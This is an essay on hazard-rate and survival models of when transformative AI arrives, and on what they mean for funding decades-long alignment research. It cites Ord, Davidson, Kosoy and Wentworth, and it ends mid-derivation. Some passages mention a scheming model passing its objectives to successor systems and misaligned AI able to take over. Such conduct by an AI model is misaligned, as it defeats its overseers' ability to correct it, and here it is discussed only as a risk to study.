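# Constant and rising hazard rates of AI arrival and the value of research that takes decades

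## Hazard rates and research that takes decades

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems act on the aims that their builders and users intend. Some of it yields tools within a year or two, but some is basic theory that may take decades to mature. Those who fund this theory run the risk that the technology it is meant to make safe will arrive before the theory is ready.

A funder with one grant to give has two applicants. One proposes a project whose results engineers could use in two years. The other proposes a research program, in which several people would work on one large question for twenty years. The program aims at something more valuable, but if transformative AI (AI capable enough to change civilisation dramatically) arrives in year twelve, the program will still have eight years to go. The funder needs to estimate the chance of that, which depends on how the yearly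 chance of arrival changes over the two decades. The yearly chance might stay constant, rise as computing power and algorithms improve, or rise for a while and then fall.

### Why arrival cuts a slow program short

In the LessWrong post *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025), Vladimir_Nesov counts agent foundations as a slow kind of alignment work. Agent foundations is the mathematical study of what it means for a system to have goals, reason and choose. Nesov allows that such work may have no hope of practical use for decades if humans do it alone. He expects quicker uses from interpretability, which examines the inner workings of trained models, and from AI control, which looks for ways to keep a model from doing harm even if its aims are bad. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, lists other slow investments,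 including founding a research field and training promising students.

More money does not always shorten research that takes decades. When each step needs the result of the step before it, twenty people may finish hardly sooner than five. *A note about differential technological development* offers a toy model in which serial time is a critical resource. Serial time is the years before advanced AI in which one piece of work can follow another.

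Ord would want many plans to pay off before AI transforms the world, and he expects plans that mature afterwards to suffer significant disruption. In a later interview with Rob Wiblin, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he treats the same threshold as the deadline for alignment. A theory of how to build safe AI helps the builders only if they have it while they are building. Once systems able to take over from humanity exist, somebody has already trained them with the methods available at the time. It may be too late for anyone to apply better methods if that training went badly, and if it went well, the new systems can probably finish the research faster than the program's staff could.

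Nesov disputes part of this. He argues that even a hopelessly incomplete agenda could serve as a prompt for future AI researchers, who might complete it quickly, and that without such agendas people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgment about what to study. In reply, Nikola Jurkovic said that the leaders of AI companies are unlikely to spend their AI workforce on an agenda they do not respect. John Wentworth answered that outsiders could do the work themselves, so long as even one leading company keeps selling access to its models. Charbel-Raphaël guessed that short timelines make long-horizon research about ten times less useful, and worried that a flawed theory would entrench bad ideas. Another commenter objected that the AI assistants would themselves be misaligned. Trust does seem to be the hard part, because only an honest AI could be trusted to finish the alignment theory,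 and much of the theory's purpose was to help people build such an AI.

Nesov's point can be included in the arithmetic by giving unfinished work partial credit. Suppose a program has probability S of maturing before AI arrives, and unfinished work keeps a fraction r of the full value. The program's expected value is then S + r(1 - S) of the full amount. Nobody has measured r, but if it is 0.1, roughly in line with Charbel-Raphaël's guess, a program with an even chance of maturing in time is worth 0.55 of its full value instead of 0.50, which would rarely change a grant decision. If r is 0.5, the program is worth 0.75, which might change it. Counting late results as worthless therefore overstates the loss somewhat, unless the unfinished theory is bad enough to do harm.

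### Hazard, survival and cumulative hazard

The mathematics for S comes from the study of mortality. Rodríguez calls the event "death" for convenience in *Survival Models*, a chapter of his Princeton course notes, but the same methods apply to the time until a marriage, a birth or a departure from a job. Here the event is the arrival of transformative AI.

The hazard rate, h(t), is the chance per year that AI arrives at time t, given that it has not arrived earlier. More exactly, it is the probability, under that condition, that AI arrives within a short interval starting at t, divided by the interval's length, in the limit as that length shrinks to zero.

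The survival probability, S(t), is the probability that transformative AI will not have arrived t years from now. The term comes from mortality statistics, but here it does not refer to human survival.

The cumulative hazard, H(t), is the hazard rate added up from now to year t. Rodríguez glosses it as "the sum of the risks you face" over the period. One equation connects it to survival:

S(t) = exp(-H(t))

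Here exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The exponential appears because the hazard rate applies only while AI has not yet arrived. If the hazard rate is 5% a year and the year is a single step, the chance that AI does not arrive that year is 95%. If the year is split into twelve months, each with a twelfth of the risk, the chance is (1 - 0.05/12)^12, or 95.11%. As the steps get shorter, the chance approaches exp(-0.05), which is 95.12%.

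So a hazard rate of 5% a year is not quite a 5% chance of arrival within the year. If the rate h holds through the year, the yearly probability is

p = 1 - exp(-h)

and the conversion back is h = -ln(1 - p), where ln is the natural logarithm. Health economists use this pair of formulas routinely. *Evaluating the health and health economic impact of the COVID-19 pandemic*, the protocol for a study of delayed cancer care in Belgium, relies on it to turn rates of relapse and survival into the probabilities that its model needs. At low rates the correction is small: 5% becomes 4.9%, and 10% becomes 9.5%. It grows quickly after that. A hazard rate of 100% a year, which sounds like certainty, gives a yearly probability of 63%, and rates above 100% are perfectly possible, since a rate is not a probability.

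None of this assumes that transformative AI will ever arrive. Rodríguez notes that hazard and survival are well defined even for events that may never happen, while the average waiting time is not. This is a practical reason to prefer them to an "expected arrival date" when transformative AI might never arrive.

For example, a constant hazard rate could be 5% a year for three years, while a rising one could be 5% in the first year, 10% in the second and 15% in the third.

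| Case | Year | Hazard rate | Chance of getting through the year | Survival at year's end | Share of probability in the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 1 | 5% | 95.1% | 95.1% | 4.9% |
| Steady | 2 | 5% | 95.1% | 90.5% | 4.6% |
| Steady | 3 | 5% | 95.1% | 86.1% | 4.4% |
| Climbing | 1 | 5% | 95.1% | 95.1% | 4.9% |
| Climbing | 2 | 10% | 90.5% | 86.1% | 9.1% |
| Climbing | 3 | 15% | 86.1% | 74.1% | 12.0% |

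The probability of surviving several years is the product of the survival probabilities for each year. In the climbing case, this is 0.951 × 0.905 × 0.861 = 0.741. Adding the hazard rates, 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.30, and taking exp(-0.30) gives the same result. Survival after two years in the climbing case equals survival after three years in the steady case, because the accumulated hazard is 0.15 in both. The order of the hazard rates doesn't affect survival over the full three years, so rates of 15%, 10% and 5% would also give 74.1%.

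Adding yearly figures and taking the exponential of minus their sum gives the correct survival probability if the figures are hazard rates, but not if they are yearly probabilities. Stanford University's *Survival analysis*, a set of course notes, draws this distinction for events that can happen only at fixed dates. If a forecaster gives 5%, 10% and 15% as probabilities for whole years, survival is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.85, or 72.7%. Adding the probabilities and taking exp(-0.30) gives 74.1%, which is too high, and subtracting their sum from 100% gives 70%, which is too low. The correct method converts each probability p into a hazard rate with -ln(1 - p) before adding. The error is about one to three percentage points over these three years, but it can be large over twenty years of high yearly probabilities, when subtraction can produce a negative survival probability.

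### The hazard rate and the share of probability in a year

The table's last column shows the share of probability in each year, which is easy to confuse with the hazard rate. The share is the chance, seen from today, that AI arrives in that particular year. It equals the survival probability at the start of the year multiplied by the chance of arrival during the year if AI has not arrived before then. In the steady case, the share falls from 4.9% to 4.6% to 4.4% even though the hazard rate is constant, because the survival probability is lower at the start of each year.

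The share can fall even while the hazard rises steeply, as happens with deaths in old age. The Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table* applies American death rates for 2022 to an imaginary 100,000 newborn girls. A woman aged 88 has a 10.9% chance of dying within the year, and a woman aged 100 has a 34.3% chance. Yet 3,877 of the original 100,000 die at 88, more than at any other age, and only 756 die at 100, because only 2,205 live to that age.

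The share is the product of the hazard rate and the surviving group. The hazard rate grows by some percentage each moment, while the surviving group shrinks by a percentage equal to the hazard rate. The share therefore rises as long as the hazard's growth rate exceeds the hazard, and falls once the hazard is larger. In the life table, the hazard for women, converted from a yearly probability, is about 11.5% a year at 88 and 13.0% at 89, and it grows by about 12% between those ages. The hazard therefore overtakes its growth rate at the age when deaths peak.

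Many AI forecasts are curves of yearly shares, which give the probability that transformative AI arrives in each year. The forecasts that Ord reproduces for Forethought tend to peak fairly soon and then have a long tail. The decline after the peak may reflect a falling hazard, or a rising hazard combined with a low probability that AI has still not arrived. Dividing each year's share by the survival probability, the chance that AI has not arrived before that year, shows which. The difference is pressing for a program already under way. If its managers reach year fifteen without transformative AI, the risk they face is the hazard for that year. Likewise, a woman of 100 has a 34.3% risk of dying within the year, while the 756 in 100,000 is a newborn's chance of dying at that age.

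### The funder's two-year and twenty-year options

Suppose the two projects cost the same, and results that come after AI arrives are worth nothing. The quick project finishes in time with probability S(2), and the slow program with probability S(20). The slow program is the better grant if its results, delivered in time, would be worth more than S(2)/S(20) times the quick project's. By the survival equation, that ratio equals exp(H(20) - H(2)), so only the hazard between year 2 and year 20 affects the comparison. If that hazard adds up to 1, the slow program's results must be worth more than about 2.7 times the quick project's, and if it adds up to 2, more than about 7.4 times. The hazard of the first two years cancels because an arrival in that period would make both projects worthless. A high chance of arrival next year therefore lowers the expected value of both grants, but is not by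 itself a reason to prefer the quick one.

Multiples of this size are not absurd. Ord says a person's best option is often several times better than the second best. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he argues that a five-year project could lose 20% or even 50% of its expected value to early arrival and still be well worth doing if its impact would otherwise be 10 or 100 times greater. For a book of his own, he allows about five years from planning to real influence, puts the chance of transformative AI within those years at about 1 in 5, and concludes that the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. He also guesses that a person whose best option takes five to ten years to produce results would still find it the best about half the time after allowing for AI timelines.

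These are one informed person's judgments about periods of five or ten years, and extending them to twenty requires a further assumption. If every five-year period carried the same 1 in 5 risk, a twenty-year program would keep 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 41%, of its value. If the later periods are riskier than the first, it would keep less.

A funder who pays for the quick project now and starts the slow one later loses something by waiting. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* makes the general point that some work valuable on long timelines loses value if postponed, because starting early is often useful. A twenty-year program that starts five years late matures in year 25, so it also faces the risk that AI arrives between years 20 and 25, when the hazard rate may be highest.

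How the hazard rate changes over time therefore deserves as much attention as its present level. Two people can agree almost exactly on the chance of transformative AI within ten years and disagree greatly about the ten years after that. Suppose one expects a constant hazard rate of 5% a year, and the other expects a rate of 2.9% now that grows at a continuous 10% a year. Both put the chance that transformative AI won't have arrived in ten years at about 61%, but for twenty years their figures are 37% and 16%. They could discuss five- and ten-year projects without noticing this disagreement, but it strongly affects the funder's choice. To justify funding the twenty-year program, the first person would need it to be worth about two and a half times as much as the two-year project, and the second about six times as much.

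## Setting the arrival event and the date the research becomes usable

The two forecasters in the funder's comparison gave a twenty-year program 37% and 16% chances of maturing in time. Both figures depend on choices made before any modelling. The funder has to name the event that would end the program's chance to help. Year twenty also has to be the year people use the results, which can be well after the researchers finish the theory.

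### Choosing the AI milestone

In his essay for Forethought, Ord defines the arrival of transformative AI by its consequences. His rough markers for the threshold are that AI could take over from humanity if it were misaligned, has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or has doubled the global rate of technological progress. Other forecasters often use AGI (artificial general intelligence, loosely AI as capable as a human across the board). Ord prefers his threshold because he thinks it matters most to someone planning a career or a strategy, since plans are likely to be disrupted after it.

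A lower threshold makes little sense as a deadline for alignment theory. Weak general AI, for example, means a single system that can pass a fixed list of tests, and forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expect it years before a stronger version. Ord mentions a February 2026 piece in *Nature* which argued that frontier AI should already count as AGI. He would set the bar higher but agrees that this is debatable. If AGI in that modest sense were the deadline, every unfinished alignment program would already have missed it, yet AI companies could still benefit from a better theory. Weak general AI is a more sensible deadline for work that such a system would make much cheaper. In the comments on Vladimir_Nesov's post, Jurkovic suggested delaying engineering-heavy projects until engineering costs less relative to other work. Someone who spends three years writing software by hand gains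 little if AI can write it in the fourth year.

Automation of AI research, when AI systems do the work of an AI company's researchers, is a more serious candidate for the arrival event. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord describes how a scheming model could pass its own objectives on to the successor it designs. One misaligned model could then compromise a line of increasingly powerful systems. If a theory is meant to make the first automated researchers trustworthy, companies need it before those researchers start work, even if AI that could take over is still some years away.

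The arrival of AI able to replace remote workers is a suitable milestone for research about work and income. Ord lists institutions for a world with little work left for humans among the slow projects worth attempting, and the people designing them should watch employment most closely. The same milestone could come far too late for alignment research. Ord compares a newly trained superintelligence to an exceptionally bright graduate, who would still be applying for entry-level jobs. He guesses that it might need another six months to twenty years to reach senior-level competence, depending on the job. If he is right, an AI could become dangerous well before it could replace most office staff.

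The deadline for a research program is the earliest event after which its results can no longer help, even if the research is about something that comes later. For alignment theory in general, the best candidate is the arrival of AI able to take over. One could argue for strong superintelligence instead, since *Theory*, a page from a review of AI safety research, describes agent foundations as work that might be useful for plans to align it. A commenter on Nesov's post pointed out that superintelligence may be a long way off even if an early form of AGI comes soon, and that aligning the early form wouldn't necessarily remove the later risk. But the extra time helps only if people are still in charge between the two. If a weaker misaligned system takes over first, nobody will be able to apply a theory of superintelligence.

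Ord's median date of 2038 is for AI that could take over the world and is also doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. Since both conditions have to hold, his median for takeover ability alone would be 2038 or earlier. A funder who uses 2038 as the deadline for alignment theory may be allowing a little too much time.

### Counting to use

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a mathematical theory of intelligent agents, sets out a plan for putting such theory to use in *AI Alignment Metastrategy*. Researchers first develop the theory until they can propose alignment protocols (procedures for building an AI that will act on its users' values) with high confidence. They then design tests that would do as little harm as possible if the theory were wrong. If the tests reveal problems, they return to the theory. Otherwise, they run more ambitious tests until they are ready to deploy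 what Kosoy calls an AI defense system, to prevent or disable unaligned AI. In her view, the plan fails mainly if somebody else creates unaligned transformative AI before that deployment. The research therefore becomes usable, for her purposes, when the system is deployed, at least one round of testing after the theory is finished.

Testing is slow partly because a proof covers only the model that the mathematician wrote down. Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) compares a proof of alignment to a proof that a security protocol is safe, which does not help if a user chooses a birthday as the password. Somebody has to check that the assumptions hold in the real system, and this may take knowledge of physics, cognitive science or evolutionary biology. In *The Plan*, which covers his own work on agent foundations, Wentworth expects most of the effort of understanding to go into crossing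 the gap between theory and practice, but expects this to be very hard only the first few times. He notes that other solid-state devices came much more easily once engineers had one working field-effect transistor.

Then other people have to learn the theory. Kosoy admits that most of the writing on her agenda is technical and leaves readers confused about its purpose, which she has had to explain repeatedly in private. Companies also need time to test an unfamiliar method on their own models and rebuild software around it. Ord's five-year estimate for his book likewise includes a year or more after publication for the book to gain influence, on top of the time for planning, finding a publisher, writing and waiting for publication. Whole fields take longer to establish. Ord first met Allan Dafoe about ten years before writing his 2026 essay, when Dafoe was trying to found the field of AI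 governance. That field now has hundreds of practitioners, but it is a success story, so a typical new field may take more than ten years.

Suppose the applicants for the twenty-year grant expect their program to go like this:

| Stage | Length | Ends in year |
|---|---|---|
| Develop the theory and publish it | 12 years | 12 |
| Build the first working application | 3 years | 15 |
| Test it, with one return to the theory | 3 years | 18 |
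| Other teams learn it and put it into real systems | 2 years | 20 |

The maturity date is year 20. In year 12 the researchers will have a theory and perhaps a good deal of recognition, but their work will not yet have made any AI safer.

### What the authors of slow agendas say about their own timing

A funder would like to fill in such a table from the applicants' own estimates, but the best-known slow agendas mostly don't include them.

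Wentworth comes closest to giving a date when the research becomes usable. In *The Plan* (2021), he expected work on agency and alignment to change character within about five years. Until then researchers would not know which questions to ask, and afterwards they would have a general roadmap and a set of tools. He allowed another 18 to 24 months to build something from the best understanding available, though he expected it to take less than twelve. The five years take researchers only as far as the roadmap, and he gave no length for the next large step, building an AI that learns human values correctly, so the two figures can't be added to get a seven-year program. He put the chance that the whole plan would work in time at better than even, with a median of 10 to 15 years until AGI. The five years run out in 2026, so a funder reading the essay today should ask him for a new estimate.

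Kosoy does not say how long her research will take. She is fairly optimistic that her agenda leads to a solution to alignment, but finds it much harder to say whether the solution will arrive in time. She writes that progress per hour of work has been pretty good and that most of the work still lies ahead. In a funding request, *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, she asked for about one year of salary and expenses so that her two-person group could hire and train a third researcher and write new papers together. The year is how long the money would last, so it can't be used to estimate when the theory will be finished.

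In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen discusses 20 and 50 years as possible waiting times for AGI. He argues that people should work on things that would save humanity if AGI takes that long, as well as on things that help within ten years. He also thinks most alignment researchers should be open to ideas that will probably help only in twenty years. He worries that if every funder pays for the top few projects on the same list, and the list favours projects that help within ten years, a project that helps in thirty years could get no money, even if everyone's forecast is right. People then stop proposing slow projects, and funders see no good ones to support. He repeats the complaint in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a later exchange with Abram Demski. This is a reasonable argument for having some slow work in the overall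 portfolio, but a funder can't use it to estimate when a particular program would mature.

If the applicants don't state a duration, the funder has to estimate one, preferably by asking them about each stage separately. The estimate will be a range of dates, and that uncertainty itself affects the probability of survival.

### Serial depth

A funder can't always bring forward a late maturity date by paying for more people, because some research steps have to wait for others. Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, called this limit serial depth. If avoiding a risk takes a lot of new and deep research, the chain of steps may be so long that starting early with a few people is better than starting late with many, who would get in each other's way.

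A rough formula shows what money can do. Let A be the years of work that must happen in order, and B the years of work, at present staffing, that people could divide among themselves. With n times the staff, the program takes

T = A + B/n

Suppose A is 12 years and B is 8. Doubling the staff cuts the program from 20 years to 16, and no amount of hiring can cut it below 12. If A is 2 and B is 18, doubling the staff cuts the program to 11 years. For the forecaster with a constant hazard rate of 5%, the survival probability rises from 37% to 45% in the first case and to 58% in the second. For the forecaster who expects a rising hazard rate, it rises from 16% to 32% in the first case and to 56% in the second.

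It would therefore help to know how large A is, but Ord was less certain about serial depth than about any other effect in his essay. His examples from the business literature spanned a couple of years at most, and he could not say how far ahead of a risk the research would have to start, or how that need compared with the danger of starting early on the wrong problem. Business projects are probably a poor guide to theories that nobody has invented yet, but they also give little support to the claim that a program has twelve years of sequential steps.

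Researchers disagree about how much extra people speed up research. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had argued that adding people to one alignment program doesn't help much. Kosoy replies in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that hers has a variety of problems people can work on in parallel, and she hopes recruiting will speed it up by a significant factor. Benson-Tilsen thinks inventing AGI requires new ideas about intelligence, with many bottlenecks between one insight and the next, so extra researchers can barely speed up the sequence. Someone who shares his view should expect a slow alignment program but also a later arrival of AGI. Someone who thinks AI needs mostly computing power while alignment needs a chain of insights should be much more worried that the alignment program won't finish in time.

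### Two simplifying assumptions

Two simplifying assumptions make the survival calculation manageable: the program has no value until its maturity date and its full value afterwards, and AI progress does not change the program's speed.

The first assumption leaves out the partial credit discussed earlier, so it makes slow programs look somewhat worse than they are. Wentworth argues that even partial progress on fundamental understanding is worth far more than extra effort on anything else. If he learned that AGI was two years away, he would spend a few more months improving his methods for extracting abstractions (the high-level concepts that a system uses), then apply them to interpretability. Part of the program's value would survive an early deadline, but he would need notice. He plans to take 18 to 24 months to build something from whatever people understand by then, and a sudden arrival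 would leave him less time.

The second assumption probably errs in the same direction, because AI tools could bring the maturity date forward, by an amount that depends on which stages they speed up. In July 2026 Ord called an AI's disproof of a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős genuinely impressive, but said that AI systems had not shown they could create new theories of mathematics. If so, AI might speed up the proofs in a program like Kosoy's but leave the search for the right concepts nearly as slow as before. AI progress can also lengthen a program. Kosoy warns that a substantially new AI design could make alignment techniques irrelevant if researchers fit them to one design after another. A general theory should suffer less, but its testing stage might have to start again. Faster AI progress also brings the deadline closer, but that effect belongs in the hazard rate.

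### Two common errors in the dates

Applicants may honestly call their project a twelve-year program because they plan to publish the theory in year 12. For that year, the forecaster with the constant hazard rate gives a survival probability of 55%, and the one with the rising rate gives 51%, so the grant looks like an even bet to both. By year 20, when the results are in use, the probabilities have fallen to 37% and 16%. Counting only to publication therefore makes the program look much safer than it is.

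The other error is to apply a forecast of one milestone to a program threatened by another. Suppose both forecasts are really about the automation of AI research, and AI able to take over arrives exactly five years later. If that later arrival is the program's deadline, the program survives to year 20 whenever automation has not happened by year 15. The probabilities of survival are then 47% and 36%. A deadline five years later raises them exactly as much as finishing the research five years sooner would.

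The mistake can also make a research program look more valuable than it is. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research organisation Epoch AI, had a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work, which may be a poor guide to when alignment theory has to be ready. Benson-Tilsen counts an AI as AGI only if it affects the world by working things out in a general way, as humanity does. He adds that a fairly narrow AI that found out how to build things atom by atom would also threaten human survival, but his dates for AGI don't cover that danger.

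Even one person's forecasts can be hard to compare when they concern different milestones. Ord reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, once had a median of 2027 for AI able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs. He later gave a median of 2030 for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo's timelines did lengthen a little in between, so part of the three-year difference reflects a change of mind, and part may come from the harder milestone.

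## Modelling AI arrival with a constant yearly chance

The simplest model of arrival has one number in it. The hazard rate h is the same every year and the forecaster knows its size, so the cumulative hazard after t years is h times t, and

S(t) = exp(-ht)

The forecaster who expects a steady 5% chance a year uses this model, which gives the earlier figures of 61% at ten years and 37% at twenty. The chance that AI has not yet arrived halves about every fourteen years. The average wait is 1/h, or twenty years, but a program that takes twenty years has only a 37% chance of finishing before AI arrives, because the small chance of a very late arrival raises the average.

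The same equation describes radioactive decay. Ord uses it in Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* to explain why AI agents do worse at longer tasks.

### Memorylessness

Under this model, the chance that transformative AI arrives in the next ten years doesn't depend on how long a funder has already waited. If it hasn't arrived by year 10, the chance that it still won't have arrived by year 20 is S(20)/S(10), or 0.37/0.61, which is 61%, the same as for the first ten years. In general, after s years without arrival, the chance of another t years without it is exp(-h(s + t)) divided by exp(-hs), which equals exp(-ht) and doesn't depend on s. Statisticians call such a model memoryless.

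Most things do not have a constant yearly chance of ending. *The Lindy effect* (Cook, 2012) compares atoms with people and technologies. An atom's expected remaining lifetime does not depend on its age. An old person can expect fewer further years than a young one, while a technology that has lasted a long time can be expected to last about as long again.

If the yearly chance of AI arrival is constant, a long wait makes arrival neither more nor less likely in the following year. A twenty-year research program that completes twelve years without AI arriving has improved its chance of finishing before AI arrives from 37% to 67%, but only because it has eight years left instead of twenty.

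### When a constant rate makes sense

The best argument for a constant rate is that AI's arrival depends on an idea nobody has had yet. In his July 2026 interview with Wiblin, Ord wondered whether further progress needs only small improvements to current systems or also rare creative ideas, such as connectionism (building intelligence out of networks of simple units). Suppose it needs one such idea, and people search for it about equally hard every year. Nobody can predict when they will find it, and a year of failed searching does not bring the discovery closer in any way an outsider could measure, so the yearly chance stays roughly the same.

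*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, cites an investigation by the research group AI Impacts into how long notable mathematical conjectures stay open. The investigation put the chance of resolving an open conjecture in the next year of research at about 1 in 170. If AI had the same yearly chance of arriving, a twenty-year research program would have an 89% chance of maturing before AI arrives. However, Davidson doubts that building AI is much like proving a conjecture, and he gives this comparison the least weight of the four he uses.

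The other reason to use a constant rate is ignorance. Someone who distrusts every theory of AI progress may see no good reason to give the 2040s a higher yearly chance of AI arrival than the 2030s, and a constant rate lets them avoid taking a position.

The model uses a known hazard rate, but a person who can't say whether the rate will rise is unlikely to know whether it is 5% or 1%. To be consistent, that person should keep the rate constant and treat its size as unknown, which changes the survival probability a good deal.

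### Laplace's rule

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident a person should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all they know is that it has risen on each of the past N days. He assumed that the chance of a sunrise is unknown but the same every day, and that every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely before any sunrises are observed.

To apply this to AI, let each year be a trial with an unknown probability p of success. For a given p, the chance of N failures in a row is (1 - p)^N. Averaged over all values of p from 0 to 1, this comes to 1/(N + 1). The chance of N + m failures in a row is likewise 1/(N + m + 1). Dividing the second average by the first gives the chance of m more failures after N have already happened:

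P(no success in the next m years) = (N + 1)/(N + m + 1)

AI researchers usually date their field from a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, so in 2026 the field has gone about 70 years without success. The chance that AI does not arrive in the next ten years is 71/81, or 88%, and for the next twenty it is 71/91, or 78%. The chance that it arrives in the next year is 1 in 72, and this falls slightly with each further year without success.

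These figures favor a slow program, but the rule behind them has an implausible starting point. With N at zero, it gives a 50% chance of success in the first year, so the people at Dartmouth should have put the chance of human-level AI at 50% within a year and 91% within ten. These numbers also depend on an arbitrary choice of trial length. Davidson shows that the 91% becomes 83% if each trial lasts two years and 99% if it lasts a month. After seventy years the length of a trial hardly matters (monthly trials also give 88% and 78%), but the starting point still does. Under Laplace's rule, the record of failure is the only reason to doubt that AI will come next year, but experience with ambitious research projects provides others.

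Davidson's *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, a shorter account of the same work, illustrates the problem using the example of a new building. If the building has stood for a month, Laplace's rule implies that it will stand for about another month, although everybody knows that buildings last for years. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* criticizes Gott's rule, which is closely related to Laplace's and also uses only age, on similar grounds. When the musical *Cats* had run for 3,885 days, Gott's rule gave 95% confidence that it would run for between 100 days and 415 years more. A range that wide is likely to be correct but has little practical use. Both works recommend including what people know about typical durations in the calculation from the start.

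### Davidson's first-trial probability

Davidson kept Laplace's method and replaced its opening guess. He calls that guess the first-trial probability, meaning the chance that the first year of serious effort succeeds. Laplace's rule is equivalent to counting one imaginary success and one imaginary failure before the real trials begin, which makes the first-trial probability 1/2. Davidson's central estimate is 1/300, equivalent to one imaginary success and 299 imaginary failures. After N real failures, the formula becomes

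P(no success in the next m years) = (N + 299)/(N + m + 299)

Davidson reached a first-trial probability of 1/300 by comparing AGI with other things people have tried to do. He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He most trusted the comparison with ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field set out to build. He listed eleven examples, with a median completion time of 75 years. Because the list contains only successes, he also made a more cautious estimate of a 25% chance of success within a century of effort, which corresponds to 1/300 for the first trial.

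Other comparisons mostly gave upper limits for the number. By his count, only the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions changed work and society as much as AGI might, which suggested a figure below 1/130. He settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, called all his arguments fairly weak, and thought a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more.

Given 64 years of failure to develop AGI by the end of 2020, this version gives a 4% chance of AGI by the end of 2036. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), a summary of the report, mistakenly gives 4% as the first-trial probability, which would have put the chance of AGI by 2036 at about 15%.

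The first column of results below is from Davidson's report. The others apply the same formula to 70 years of failure.

| First-trial probability | AGI by 2036, as seen from 2020 | Survival for ten years from 2026 | Survival for twenty years from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 20% | 88% | 78% |
| 1/50 | 12% | 92% | 86% |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 94% | 89% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 97% | 95% |
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 99% | 98% |

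Past failure has little effect on the estimates in the lower rows of the table. Sixty-four failures cut Laplace's yearly chance from 1/2 to 1/66, but they cut Davidson's only from 1/300 to 1/364. Someone who expected AGI to take centuries isn't much surprised that it didn't arrive in six decades. Davidson concluded that the failure to build AGI by 2020 was no reason to put the chance of it by 2036 below about 5%. A forecaster who used this model and gave a lower chance must have thought, before research began, that AGI would be extremely hard to build.

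How much a person should learn from failure also depends on how firmly they held their first guess. Davidson's framework represents this with a separate parameter, the number of imaginary successes. Starting from a yearly chance of 1/100, fifty years of failure reduce it to 1/150 with one imaginary success, to 1/600 with a tenth of one, and only to 1/105 with ten. He preferred values between a half and one because he thought fifty years of failure should lower such an estimate noticeably but not drastically.

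The same reasoning applies to the possibility that transformative AI never arrives. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023) describes a correction to Laplace that gives some probability to a rule having no exceptions. If we start with even odds that AI is impossible, and use Laplace's rule for the case where it is possible, seventy years of failure make impossibility 98.6% likely. The figure is so high mostly because Laplace's rule made seventy years of failure very unlikely. Davidson's central case started with a 10% chance that AGI is impossible. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the same seventy years raise that chance only to about 12%.

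### What the 4% left out

Davidson meant the 4% as a starting point for other people to revise, not as his own forecast. He asked what someone should believe if they had been isolated since 1956 and had received only a yearly note on how much effort was going into AI and whether anyone had built AGI. To get that starting point, he deliberately left out of the note what AI systems could do. His own overall figure for 2036, which also counted trials by researchers and computing power, was 8%.

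In 2021 he thought the omission made his near-term numbers too high, since the best systems of the day were nowhere near AGI. A reader in 2026 would more likely worry that they are too low. Updated to the present, the calendar-year calculation gives about a 3% chance of AGI by the end of 2038. Ord, who takes account of what AI systems can do, has a median of 2038 for transformative AI, which means he puts the chance of it arriving by then at about 50%. The two milestones differ somewhat, but not by enough to explain a gap between 3% and 50%.

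So the 95% in the table is a poor estimate of a twenty-year program's chances today. It is a careful estimate of what one should have believed without looking at the technology, but a funder can take the technology into account.

### Why the estimated hazard falls

This criticism does not rule out the method, because a constant hazard rate of unknown size can start from any present-day estimate. If a funder thinks the hazard rate is equally likely to be 10% or 2% a year and will never change, the average is 6% a year.

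In a set of 1,000 possible futures, suppose 500 have a high hazard rate of 10% and 500 have a low one. After twenty years, transformative AI will still not have arrived in 68 of the high-hazard futures and 335 of the low-hazard ones, a total of 403, so survival is 40%. A funder in one of those 403 futures should put the chance that the hazard rate is 10% at 68 in 403, or 17%, which lowers the estimated hazard rate to 3.3%.

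| Years without arrival | Chance that the rate is 10% | Estimated hazard rate | Survival | Survival at a flat 6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 6.0% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 31% | 4.5% | 59% | 55% |
| 20 | 17% | 3.3% | 40% | 30% |
| 30 | 8% | 2.7% | 30% | 17% |

In this example, the estimated hazard rate falls even though the rate in each possible future stays constant, because AI has already arrived in most of the futures with high rates. Survival is also no longer memoryless. A program has a 59% chance of surviving the first ten years, but one that does has a 68% chance of surviving the next ten.

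The funder should average the two survival probabilities. The common mistake is to average the two hazard rates instead and use the resulting 6% for the whole period. For a twenty-year program, that gives a survival probability of 30%, which is too low: the correct probability is about a third higher, on the same beliefs about AI.

Biologists and economists have studied this effect under other names. Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, started from experiments on how people value delayed rewards. If a reward might fall through at a known, constant hazard rate, its value should shrink by the same percentage for each year of delay. The people in the experiments behaved as if the hazard rate fell with delay. Sozou's explanation was that they might not know the hazard rate. In Collins's description of the idea in *Evolution and irrationality*, a person can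 revise their estimate of the danger as time passes.

*A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* gives the resulting curve. In the notation used here, it is

S(t) = 1/(1 + kt)

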